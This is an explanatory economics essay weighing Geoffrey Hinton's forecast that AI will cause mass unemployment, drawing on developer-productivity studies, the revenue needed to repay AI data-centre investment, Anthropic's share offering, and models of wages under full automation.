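Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. If the two counted equally, doubling the code alone would raise output by 21% at that elasticity, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

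Bottlenecks like these protect jobs, because a company that dismissed its reviewers would release less. But they also found that while more new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, people's total use of new apps did not increase in any of them. If customers don't want the results, the backlog of ideas that Huang is counting on will not save many programmers' jobs. However, the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where demand could be much stronger.

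*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each of them completed. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have had other causes. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the number of changes by 1.46. The changes did not get smaller, and the share that developers later had to undo did not rise.

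Reviewing became the bottleneck. Changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded largely by having AI review changes too. Automated review rose from 19% of changes to 84%, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. A bottleneck therefore protects a job only until AI can do that step too, and here most of the shift took less than a year.

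The company does not seem to have used AI to shrink its workforce. Total code changes grew 3.1-fold and changes per active developer grew 2.1-fold, so the number of people submitting code grew by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had written little code before. The company did not limit its spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard it as an unusually favorable case, so other employers may see smaller gains.

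### What happened to displaced workers before

People have predicted mass unemployment from machines for centuries, but employment has recovered every time so far. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

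Acemoglu and Restrepo report that total demand for labor in the American economy rose as farming mechanized in the 19th century. Between 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labor's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But production was shifting to industry, which needed more labor for the same output, and new factory jobs raised labor's share of industrial income from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

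The recovery often came too late for the people who had lost their work. In Britain, factories quickly displaced the handloom weavers after 1815, and Autor and Thompson write that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. New work also tends to go to different people. Displaced factory workers, they note, rarely became computer programmers.

Optimists sometimes overlook the bookkeeping jobs lost in this history. Klein says the electronic spreadsheet of 1979 was supposed to put bookkeepers out of work, but the number of accountants then quadrupled over 40 years. Accountants and bookkeepers, however, are different people with different training. The accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's comparison, who did much of the bookkeeping, lost almost a third of their jobs over roughly the same period.

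New tasks also offset less of the labor demand lost to automation than they once did. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand for American labor by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. The split is approximate because they did not observe the tasks directly but inferred them from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain. Still, unemployment in 2017 was about 4%. Thirty years of weaker replacement had reduced workers' share of the gains without causing mass unemployment, and the same could happen with AI.

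### Hinton's reply

Hinton answers that earlier machines replaced only muscle or a single skill, while AI as capable as a person could also do the jobs that displaced people move to. Some economists agree that such AI would be a break with the past. A Carnegie Endowment report (2026) quotes Anton Korinek's view that if the attempt to build artificial general intelligence succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution".

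The claim that earlier machines replaced only muscle is weak. Autor and Thompson note that Industrial Revolution factories destroyed the value of skills that artisans had spent decades learning, and left people the simple, grueling work of tending the machines. Computers later took over much mental work.

Hinton's argument about AI's generality is stronger. Until recently, engineers could automate a task only if someone could write down the rules for it. Nobody could do that for many tasks, including ones people do easily, such as riding a bicycle or recognizing a face. Autor and Thompson consider AI profoundly different because it learns from examples, as people do. That removes a barrier that used to protect a lot of work from automation, including kinds of work that didn't exist yet.

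The task model cannot settle the dispute, because Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that people give up less by doing them than machines would. They mention in a footnote that some new tasks suit machines better. The model therefore shows how new tasks help workers, but it doesn't establish that AI will leave any for them. The assumption that people will have the advantage in new tasks comes from history, and it gets weaker the faster AI can learn new work.

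Hinton's reply is weak for AI that does 40% of an occupation's tasks, where demand and bottlenecks matter much more. It becomes stronger as AI starts to do the work that AI itself creates. Checking machine-written code is a new task of the past few years, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people did less and less careful checking. The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

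## Whether spending on AI pays off only if AI replaces workers

Hinton's other reason for expecting AI to replace workers is financial. Technology companies are putting roughly a trillion dollars into data centers and chips. Chatbot subscriptions won't repay that much, so the companies must be counting on a more valuable product, which he thinks is a cheap substitute for workers. An employer who spends $50,000 a year on a clerk might pay $12,500 a year for software that does the clerk's job, but hardly anyone would pay that much for a chatbot.

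At Georgetown, Hinton called the replacement of workers only one of the main sources of income. He had made a stronger claim on Bloomberg TV 18 days earlier, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025). Asked whether the investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he answered, "I believe that it can't," and added that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor." Replacing workers only has to bring in a large part of the revenue for the Georgetown claim to be true, but the Bloomberg claim is false if any realistic mix of other income would cover the cost.

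His talk of companies "betting" on replacement also mixes three claims:

- Investors expect AI to replace workers.
- The spending cannot pay off unless AI replaces workers.
- AI will replace workers.

Investors could expect replacement and be wrong, and AI could replace workers without making its investors any money.

### What the companies spend and earn

Hinton did not say what period his trillion dollars covered. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expected at the time of his Bloomberg interview to raise their combined capital expenditure from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next fiscal year, and OpenAI had announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure deals. Capital expenditure is spending on equipment that lasts for years, mainly data centers and chips for these companies.

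The four companies' spending plans soon exceeded that forecast. By February 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). By the end of April the plans had risen to as much as $725 billion, according to Malik's *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* (2026). The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* later put 2026 spending at $700 billion and said that Wall Street forecasts for 2027 could top $1 trillion. By these figures, the four companies will spend about $2 trillion in three years, though some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary computing.

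Revenue is much smaller but has grown faster. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on Anthropic's stock market filings. Sacra estimates that by the end of October Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year.

OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated by subtracting Anthropic's from the two companies' combined revenue. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined figure at about $100 billion a year. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic's revenue at $47 billion a year in May and more than $65 billion at the end of July. That leaves between $35 billion and $53 billion for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI has not grown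 since, customers now pay the two companies about $115 billion to $135 billion a year.

Adding the cloud companies' revenue to this total would count some money twice. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue reached $20 billion in the spring, 63% more than a year earlier, according to Business Chief's *Big Tech Earnings*. But some of that revenue comes from AI companies, which pay Google partly with money from their own customers. Anthropic alone has committed at least $121 billion to Google for hosting.

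In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. But its suppliers have paid for most of the equipment. Tully (2026) noted with surprise in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own equipment in the first half of the year. The suppliers will get their money back over many years, and only if Anthropic can keep paying them.

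By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Half of that falls due before 2031, which is about $105 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for every dollar it spends on computing, Anthropic would need revenue of about $180 billion a year on average, more than double its October rate.

### The revenue needed to repay a trillion dollars

A simple formula gives the yearly revenue that an investment has to bring in:

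required yearly revenue = (C ÷ L + r × C) ÷ m

C is the amount spent, L is the number of years the equipment lasts, and r is the yearly return investors want. The margin m is the share of revenue left after subtracting running costs such as electricity and salaries, but not the cost of the equipment wearing out.

Suppose that companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, investors want a 10% annual return, and running costs take half of revenue. Replacing worn-out equipment then costs $200 billion a year, and the investors' return adds another $100 billion. To cover both after running costs, companies need $600 billion a year from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about a fifth of that.

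If all $600 billion comes from AI that sells for a quarter of the wages it replaces, employers stop paying $2.4 trillion in wages. An analyst whom Nolan quotes puts US output at $32.5 trillion a year. Pay and benefits make up roughly half of that, or about $16 trillion, so the lost wages would be 15% of all US pay and benefits. That is about 24 million jobs at average pay. If none of those people found other work and all of them kept looking, US unemployment would be about 18%, higher than at any time since the 1930s.

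But AI companies sell to the whole world. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and if half of that also goes to workers as pay, $2.4 trillion is only 4% of the world's pay.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| What changes | Revenue needed per year ($ billion) | Pay displaced ($ billion) | Share of US pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 2,400 | 15% |
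| Equipment lasts three years | 867 | 3,467 | 22% |
| Equipment lasts eight years | 450 | 1,800 | 11% |
| Investors want 15% | 700 | 2,800 | 18% |
| Margin is 70% | 429 | 1,714 | 11% |
| AI sells for half the wage | 600 | 1,200 | 8% |
| AI sells for a tenth of the wage | 600 | 6,000 | 38% |
| Outlay is $2 trillion | 1,200 | 4,800 | 30% |

The formula somewhat overstates the yearly cost because it includes a return on the full $1 trillion every year, even though customers will have repaid part of it after the first year. A $1 trillion loan at 10%, repaid in five equal yearly installments, would cost $264 billion a year instead of $300 billion, reducing the revenue needed to about $530 billion.

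The price of AI has the largest effect on how much pay workers lose. The cheaper AI is compared with a worker, the more workers its makers have to replace to earn the same revenue. A June article in Fortune (2026) says the price of running AI models is falling by 30 to 50% a year because of competition from models that anyone can download. If prices fall 40% a year, a company has to sell about 1.67 times as much AI work each year to keep its revenue level. It can still make a profit if its costs fall as fast as its prices.

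The companies also plan to spend much more than a single trillion dollars. If they spent a trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years, they would always have $5 trillion of it in use, and under the starting assumptions they would need $3 trillion of revenue a year. If all of that revenue came from replacing workers at a quarter of their wages, AI would replace workers who earn $12 trillion a year, a fifth of the world's total pay. Fortune reported a lower estimate from the consulting firm Bain & Company, which calculates that the companies will need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. Bain expects AI revenue to fall $800 billion short of that.

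### Employers can also pay for higher output

Employers could pay the amount that AI has to earn under this calculation without dismissing anyone. If all American workers kept their jobs and AI helped them produce extra output worth 15% of their pay, that output would be worth $2,400 billion. If employers paid a quarter of it to AI companies, the companies would receive $600 billion, the same amount as they would from replacing workers.

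The main weakness in what Hinton told Bloomberg is that an AI company earns the same whether a law firm uses its software to do the same work with fewer lawyers or to take on more cases with the same number. The firm can take on more cases only if clients want the extra work, so Hinton's financial argument depends on how elastic demand is.

Extra output of $2,400 billion would be a large increase, equal to about 7% of US output or roughly four years of normal productivity growth, and customers would have to want all of it. A saved salary is also easier to see in a company's accounts than better work. Hinton may therefore be right that employers will pay most readily for software that lets them cut staff.

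Anthropic's revenue gives both sides some support. Payment by usage brought in 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, so Hinton was right that subscriptions would not be the main source of money. With usage pricing, a customer pays for the amount of work the AI does, which is closer to paying a worker than to buying a program. But the customer may still need all of its staff. The company that He and colleagues studied set no limit on its AI spending, and the number of people submitting code there went up.

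Employers spend an average of less than $75 a month on AI for each business user who does not write code, or less than $900 a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. An average American worker costs about $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, so the software pays for itself if it saves that worker 18 hours a year. At this price, employers are buying a tool, because software that could do the whole job would be worth far more. But a cheap tool can still eliminate jobs. For example, a chatbot alone let Hinton's niece answer five times as many letters.

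### How much the alternatives could bring in

Nobody knows how much AI could earn without replacing anyone, but a rough estimate is possible for each source.

OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. If two billion people eventually use chatbots and 10% of them pay $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $48 billion a year. If 25% pay, the total would be $120 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* reports that SpaceX, which also owns Musk's AI business, put the market for consumer AI subscriptions far higher, at $760 billion, in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. At $20 a month, more than three billion people outside China and Russia would have to subscribe to reach that figure.

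**Advertising.** OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. Meta, one of the most successful sellers of online advertising, earns roughly $60 a year per user. One billion chatbot users at $25 each would bring in $25 billion a year, and two billion at $60 would bring in $120 billion. Some of this would be money that advertisers now spend on Google's search engine, and moving it to chatbots would not help Alphabet recoup its own investment. But Alphabet and Meta can also use AI to make their existing advertisements more effective, and the extra income would not show up as AI revenue.

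Renting out computers through cloud services is mostly another way to sell AI, so the other estimates already include most of this revenue. Only ordinary computing, such as storing a shop's records, adds to the total. If ordinary computing raised the big cloud companies' sales by a tenth, from very roughly $400 billion a year, it would bring in $40 billion.

AI tools that raise workers' output could bring in about $126 billion a year. This assumes that employers pay $75 a month for half of the 100 million Americans in office, sales, professional and management jobs ($45 billion a year), that companies abroad pay the same total, and that tools for 30 million programmers worldwide cost $100 a month each ($36 billion a year). In a better case, the total would be $450 billion a year if American employers paid for all 100 million workers, companies abroad paid twice the American total, and each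 programmer's tools cost $500 a month.

**New products.** AI might design drugs that nobody would otherwise have found. The world spends about $1.7 trillion a year on medicines, and 5% of that would be $85 billion. For now, income from such drugs is close to zero. Anthropic has not reported any significant revenue from scientific research.

| Source | Cautious estimate ($ billion a year) | Hopeful estimate ($ billion a year) |
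|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 48 | 120 |
| Advertising | 25 | 120 |
| Ordinary cloud services | 0 | 40 |
| Tools that raise output | 126 | 450 |
| New products | 0 | 85 |
| Total | 199 | 815 |

These are guesses, but they are good enough to test Hinton's claim. The hopeful total would cover the $600 billion a year that a $1 trillion investment needs, so "I believe that it can't" was too strong for the sum he discussed. It would not cover the $1.2 trillion a year needed for a $2 trillion investment, which is about what the four companies will have spent by the end of 2027. Hinton's argument has become stronger since he made it because the companies are spending so much more.

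Revenue from tools is the most uncertain item. If American employers paid $400 a month per office worker instead of $75, they alone would spend $480 billion a year. The higher price is less than 5% of what an average worker costs, so it would be reasonable for software that made people 10% more productive. Whether AI raises productivity that much across ordinary office work matters more to Hinton's claim than any change in subscriptions or advertising.

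### What investors expect

The best evidence that investors expect AI to replace workers is how AI companies describe their market to investors. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion a year. According to Nolan, Anthropic based the figure on all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor, told Nolan that the market for software that does a job from start to finish is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

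That supports Hinton's description of the bet, but the number itself, about half of all the pay in the world, is of little use. Uber made a similar claim in 2019, when it put its market at $6 trillion by counting every mile that people travel by car or public transport. SpaceX reached $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business uses of AI, by starting from the size of the world's digital economy rather than from wages. Brunicki said professional investors will probably treat Anthropic's figure as a mission statement and estimate the company's revenue from its contracts and products.

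The price of Anthropic's shares is better evidence, because investors put their own money behind it. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on 18 November. At that price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50 (Harmantas, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% in Nasdaq debut after record IPO*), which made the company worth about $2 trillion. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, had already pointed out that a valuation of that size calls for profits like Amazon's.

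Those profits would not require mass unemployment. If investors pay 25 times yearly profit, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $60 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs $200 billion of revenue a year, close to the sales Anthropic reportedly hopes for by the end of the decade. Even if all of that revenue came from replacing workers and charging a quarter of their wages, those workers' pay would total $800 billion, a little over 1% of all pay worldwide. Someone could buy the shares at $83 and still agree with the economists who expect most people to keep working.

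Anthropic's legal form is also an exception to Hinton's claim, made to Bartlett, that companies have to maximize profits. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty doesn't stop it from selling software that replaces workers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. If the plan works, the work of Anthropic's own researchers could be among the first to be replaced.

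### Why the bet could fail

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would have to raise at least $207 billion by 2030 and would still not be profitable by then. This gives OpenAI a reason to try to sell replacements for workers, but it could also find more investors, build fewer data centers or run out of money. Such figures therefore do not prove some readers' claim that OpenAI will have to replace workers on a huge scale. They also do not show whether the software will be good enough or whether employers will buy it. HSBC's estimate also predates the very rapid growth in AI revenue in 2026.

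In the autumn of 2026, markets were volatile in the weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading because investors wondered whether valuations had risen too far too fast, Krudy reported. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, called Anthropic's opening valuation "too rich for our tastes". He said much was unknown about the size of the market and about companies' moats, or protection from competitors. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, advised people to think twice before buying the shares at the offering or right after it, because a better chance often comes much later.

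Neither man said that AI could do less work than people had thought. Share prices, whether high or falling, don't prove whether AI will replace workers, because they depend on what investors expect companies to earn, and those expectations can change within a week.

Investors had reacted inconsistently to companies' spending plans all year. In April, Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% after it announced higher spending, while Meta's fell more than 6% after a similar announcement (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after it announced the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its spending plans again.

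Profits for investors and job losses for workers can also come apart completely.

| | AI companies earn enough | AI companies do not earn enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers | Employers pay high prices for AI that does people's jobs | Competition makes AI so cheap that employers and customers keep the savings |
| AI replaces few workers | Employers pay for AI because their staff produce more | Employers buy too little, and data centers stand idle |

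Hinton told Bloomberg about the outcome in which AI replaces workers and the spending on it pays off. AI could also replace workers while its investors lose money, which would be just as bad for workers, and falling prices make this a real possibility. Something similar happened in Britain in the late 1840s, when many railway investors lost their money but trains still put the long-distance stagecoaches out of business.

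The bottom right corner could also lead to job losses. Companies have promised to pay for data centers long before they know whether anyone will need them. Oracle has $248 billion of data center leases that run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often last only five. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion of computing contracts in its October filing. The credit rating agency Moody's warned in July that spending plans could weaken the credit of six large companies, including Oracle, Amazon and Meta. If customers bought much less AI than these companies expect, the companies would stop building data centers. Electricians and construction workers would be among the first to lose their jobs, even though AI had not replaced them.

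## What happens to jobs and pay if AI can do any work

Hinton's claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go depends on AI that can do every job at least as well as people, which does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, reports that in November 2026 the group tested six models on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

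Even if AI and robots become able to do any work, mass unemployment might not follow. Everyone could instead have a job at very low pay. Which of the two happens would depend on wage laws and on what other income people have.

### Why people could still have work

Economists often answer Hinton with comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does everything better. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted in 2026. One unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour by seeing patients, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour by seeing patients. To complete the example, suppose the doctor would produce only $50 an hour as an engineer.

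| The AI's hour | The person's hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Seeing a patient | $2,200 |
| Engineering | No work | $2,000 |
| Half of each | No work | $1,500 |
| Seeing a patient | Engineering | $1,050 |

The AI is five times as good a doctor as the person, but each hour it spends on medicine means $2,000 less engineering work. So it is best for the human doctor to treat the patient.

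This works because there is only one unit of computing power. With two, AI could both do the engineering and see the patient. Smith accepts this and claims only that people could keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

Computing power is scarce now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. But supply is growing quickly too, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

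Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run on the chips that can be built with memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Running day and night, the best agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If capacity then kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match the hours of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers between mid-2029 and late 2030. These dates are probably too early, because companies also need chips to train new models.

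Smith replies that comparative advantage still applies no matter how much computing power there is. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more, and the best uses of AI become more valuable, so it is never worth using AI for everything. If that is right, people will always have something useful to do, though they may not earn much for it.

### The wage ceiling

No employer will pay a person more than a machine that does the same work costs. In Smith's example, a fifth of a unit of computing power produces as much medicine in an hour as the human doctor does, which limits the doctor's pay:

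wage ceiling = price of a unit of computing power × (person's output ÷ machine's output)

When an hour of computing power rents for $2,000, the fifth of it needed for the appointment costs $400. The doctor is cheaper and can earn up to $200, the full value of the appointment. If the rent falls to $500, the doctor can charge at most $100, and if it falls to $50, at most $10. At that point the doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has patients, but earns 95% less than the original $200.

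AI has been getting cheaper very fast. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a test of PhD-level science, on which the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline slows over time, and two years after a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it is falling 4.7-fold a year.

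Other methods give much slower rates of decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark results and found that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year.

The table applies these three rates to a made-up machine that can do an average American's job and costs $200 an hour at the start. An average worker costs an employer about $50 an hour.

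| Years from now | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost falls 4.7-fold a year | Cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 | $15.38 | $42.55 | $100 |
| 2 | $1.18 | $9.05 | $50 |
| 3 | $0.09 | $1.93 | $25 |
| 4 | Under 1 cent | $0.41 | $12.50 |

At the fastest rate, the machine becomes cheaper than the average worker in about six months and cheaper than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour in about 15 months. At the slowest rate, the first takes two years and the second takes nearly five.

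Even the slowest column may be too fast, because it is based on the cost of reaching a benchmark score rather than the cost of doing a job. A benchmark question is short and complete and has a known answer, whereas an employee often has to work out what the question is, and someone has to check the result. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that retries, checks and human approval make up much of the cost of real work, and that this cost will fall far more slowly. Zhu has similar evidence that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models use so many more tokens.

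How fast AI gets cheaper also varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Physical work also requires robots, which need motors, metal and batteries. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI has been getting cheaper 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. An accountant's wage ceiling could therefore fall years before a plumber's.

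For all these reasons, the 13-fold rate is a poor forecast of wages. But once machines can do every job, any drop in their cost lowers the ceiling on wages, and a slower drop only gives workers more time.

A low wage would also buy more than it does now, because AI would make goods cheaper. Suppose a week's groceries take one hour of work, by a person or a machine, plus $10 of land, energy and materials. At a wage of $50 an hour, the groceries cost $60, so an hour's pay buys 83% of them. At $5 an hour, they cost $15 and an hour's pay buys a third. At 50 cents, it buys about 5%. If groceries took only work, an hour's pay would buy all of them at any wage. Workers' living standards therefore depend heavily on whether land, energy and materials get cheaper along with AI.

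### What economists' models predict

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the transition to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. In their model, machines can do all tasks below a certain difficulty, and that limit rises over time. The economy needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

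Wages then depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines are built. The table shows a simple example with 100 people, 100 equally important tasks, and machines that each do as much work as one person.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Machines per automated task | People per remaining task | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 5 | 2.5 | High, because people are scarce |
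| 80 | 300 | 3.75 | 5 | Fall to what a machine earns |
| 80 | 900 | 11.25 | 5 | High again |
| 100 | 300 or more | 3 or more | No tasks remain | Equal to what a machine earns |

In the second row, 20 tasks are too few for 100 people, so some of them go back to work that machines also do and are paid only what a machine would cost. Building more machines solves the problem because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again. When machines can do all 100 tasks, building more machines no longer helps.

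Korinek and Suh conclude that wages collapse at full automation however much people save and invest. They simulated full automation arriving in 20 years and in five, the two ends of the estimate Hinton gave in May 2023. Wages collapsed, while output grew about ten times as fast as in their ordinary scenario. In another simulation, AI automated many office tasks at once but left a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapsed there too, then recovered once there were enough machines. Wages can rise forever if there are enough tasks of unlimited difficulty, but Hinton's condition rules that out.

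Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, which the economy could grow without.

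In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, the amount of engineering would keep growing while the amount of medicine stayed fixed. Medicine would become so valuable that AI would be used for it too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while they are cheaper than the computing power needed to replace them.

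Restrepo finds that labor's share of national income then falls toward zero. If computers can do nine times as much work as the whole workforce, workers receive at most 10% of income, and at 99 times, at most 1%. But total wages never drop below their level before AI. To prove this, he imagines that some workers set up a zone without AI and produce everything as they did before. They would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy workers as a group must earn at least that much outside it.

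This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy before AI has no computing power, and labor is its only scarce resource. In Korinek and Suh's, machines already do many tasks, and people earn a premium because the machines are of little use without them. Full automation destroys that premium. Today's economy is much more like Korinek and Suh's, so Restrepo's result should not reassure today's workers much. He also admits that his proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI's owners want, although he expects AI to increase the supply of both. The proof covers only workers' total pay, so workers in a particular occupation can still lose a large part of their pay suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

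In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining such AI in economic terms. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin treat Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that even a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than doing everything itself.

In both models, wages adjust until employers have a use for all the labor on offer, so neither could have predicted mass unemployment under any assumptions about AI. Their results are about pay, and Hinton's forecast would require something to stop wages from falling far enough to keep everyone employed.

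### Mass unemployment or very low pay

A minimum wage could do that. Suppose the ceiling on a clerk's pay falls to $5 an hour while the legal minimum stays at $7.25. Employers will buy the machine because they can't legally hire a clerk for $5. Without the minimum, the clerk could have the job but would be poor. The minimum doesn't apply to self-employed people, so some displaced workers would probably sell their services directly for whatever they could get.

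People with savings, a working partner or government payments can refuse a job that pays $5 and leave the labor force. Benefits that go only to people looking for work would keep them in the labor force.

| | People have little other income | People have enough other income |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage is above the ceiling | Many look for work and find none | Few people work and few look |
| No minimum wage above the ceiling | Nearly everyone works for very low pay | People work mainly if they enjoy it |

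The mass unemployment Hinton predicts could happen only in a country that keeps its minimum wage and gives people without jobs too little to live on. The United States is fairly close to that now. The future Musk describes would require an income that people can live on without a job.

If the ceiling on pay falls below the cost of food and shelter, a full-time job won't pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I’m worried about job loss* argues that comparative advantage is reassuring only if most workers have judgment or knowledge of their workplace that AI lacks. Under Hinton's condition, no worker has such judgment or knowledge.

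### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then eliminated it, and Leontief expected the role of human labor to shrink in the same way. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that people stopped using them because they needed stables on city land and a lot of human care, and that land and labor became more valuable for other purposes. A horse's work became worth less than the cost of keeping the horse, and a person's wage could similarly fall below the cost of living.

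Workers differ from the horses that tractors replaced because people own things and vote. Many workers own shares through their pensions, and a democratic government that let most of its citizens starve would not last long. The more usual objection to the comparison is that people can learn new work. That objection is weaker because it fails under Hinton's condition that AI can do any work, including the new work.

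Smith relies on this political objection when he considers energy, which people and AI both need. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, other people could not afford fuel or food. As a precedent, he cites research suggesting that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 19th century. Smith thinks most governments would step in. He also doubts that energy is what limits AI, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

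The comparison with horses is therefore a sound warning about wages but a weak prediction of what will happen to people, because voters can decide to support citizens whose work is worth very little. They can also keep AI scarce. When Smith reposted the essay, he added that it could be read as a case for limiting data centers, though perhaps not with the hard cap that Sanders wants. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could help workers considerably, but would mean giving up a growing share of output. Sanders defends his halt to new data centers mainly on other grounds, but it would also keep the wage ceiling higher for as long as it kept computing power scarce.

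### Work that people want a person to do

The wage ceiling does not apply where customers want a person to do the work. Gates's example was baseball. Chess is a better one, because a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and people still watch human champions. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

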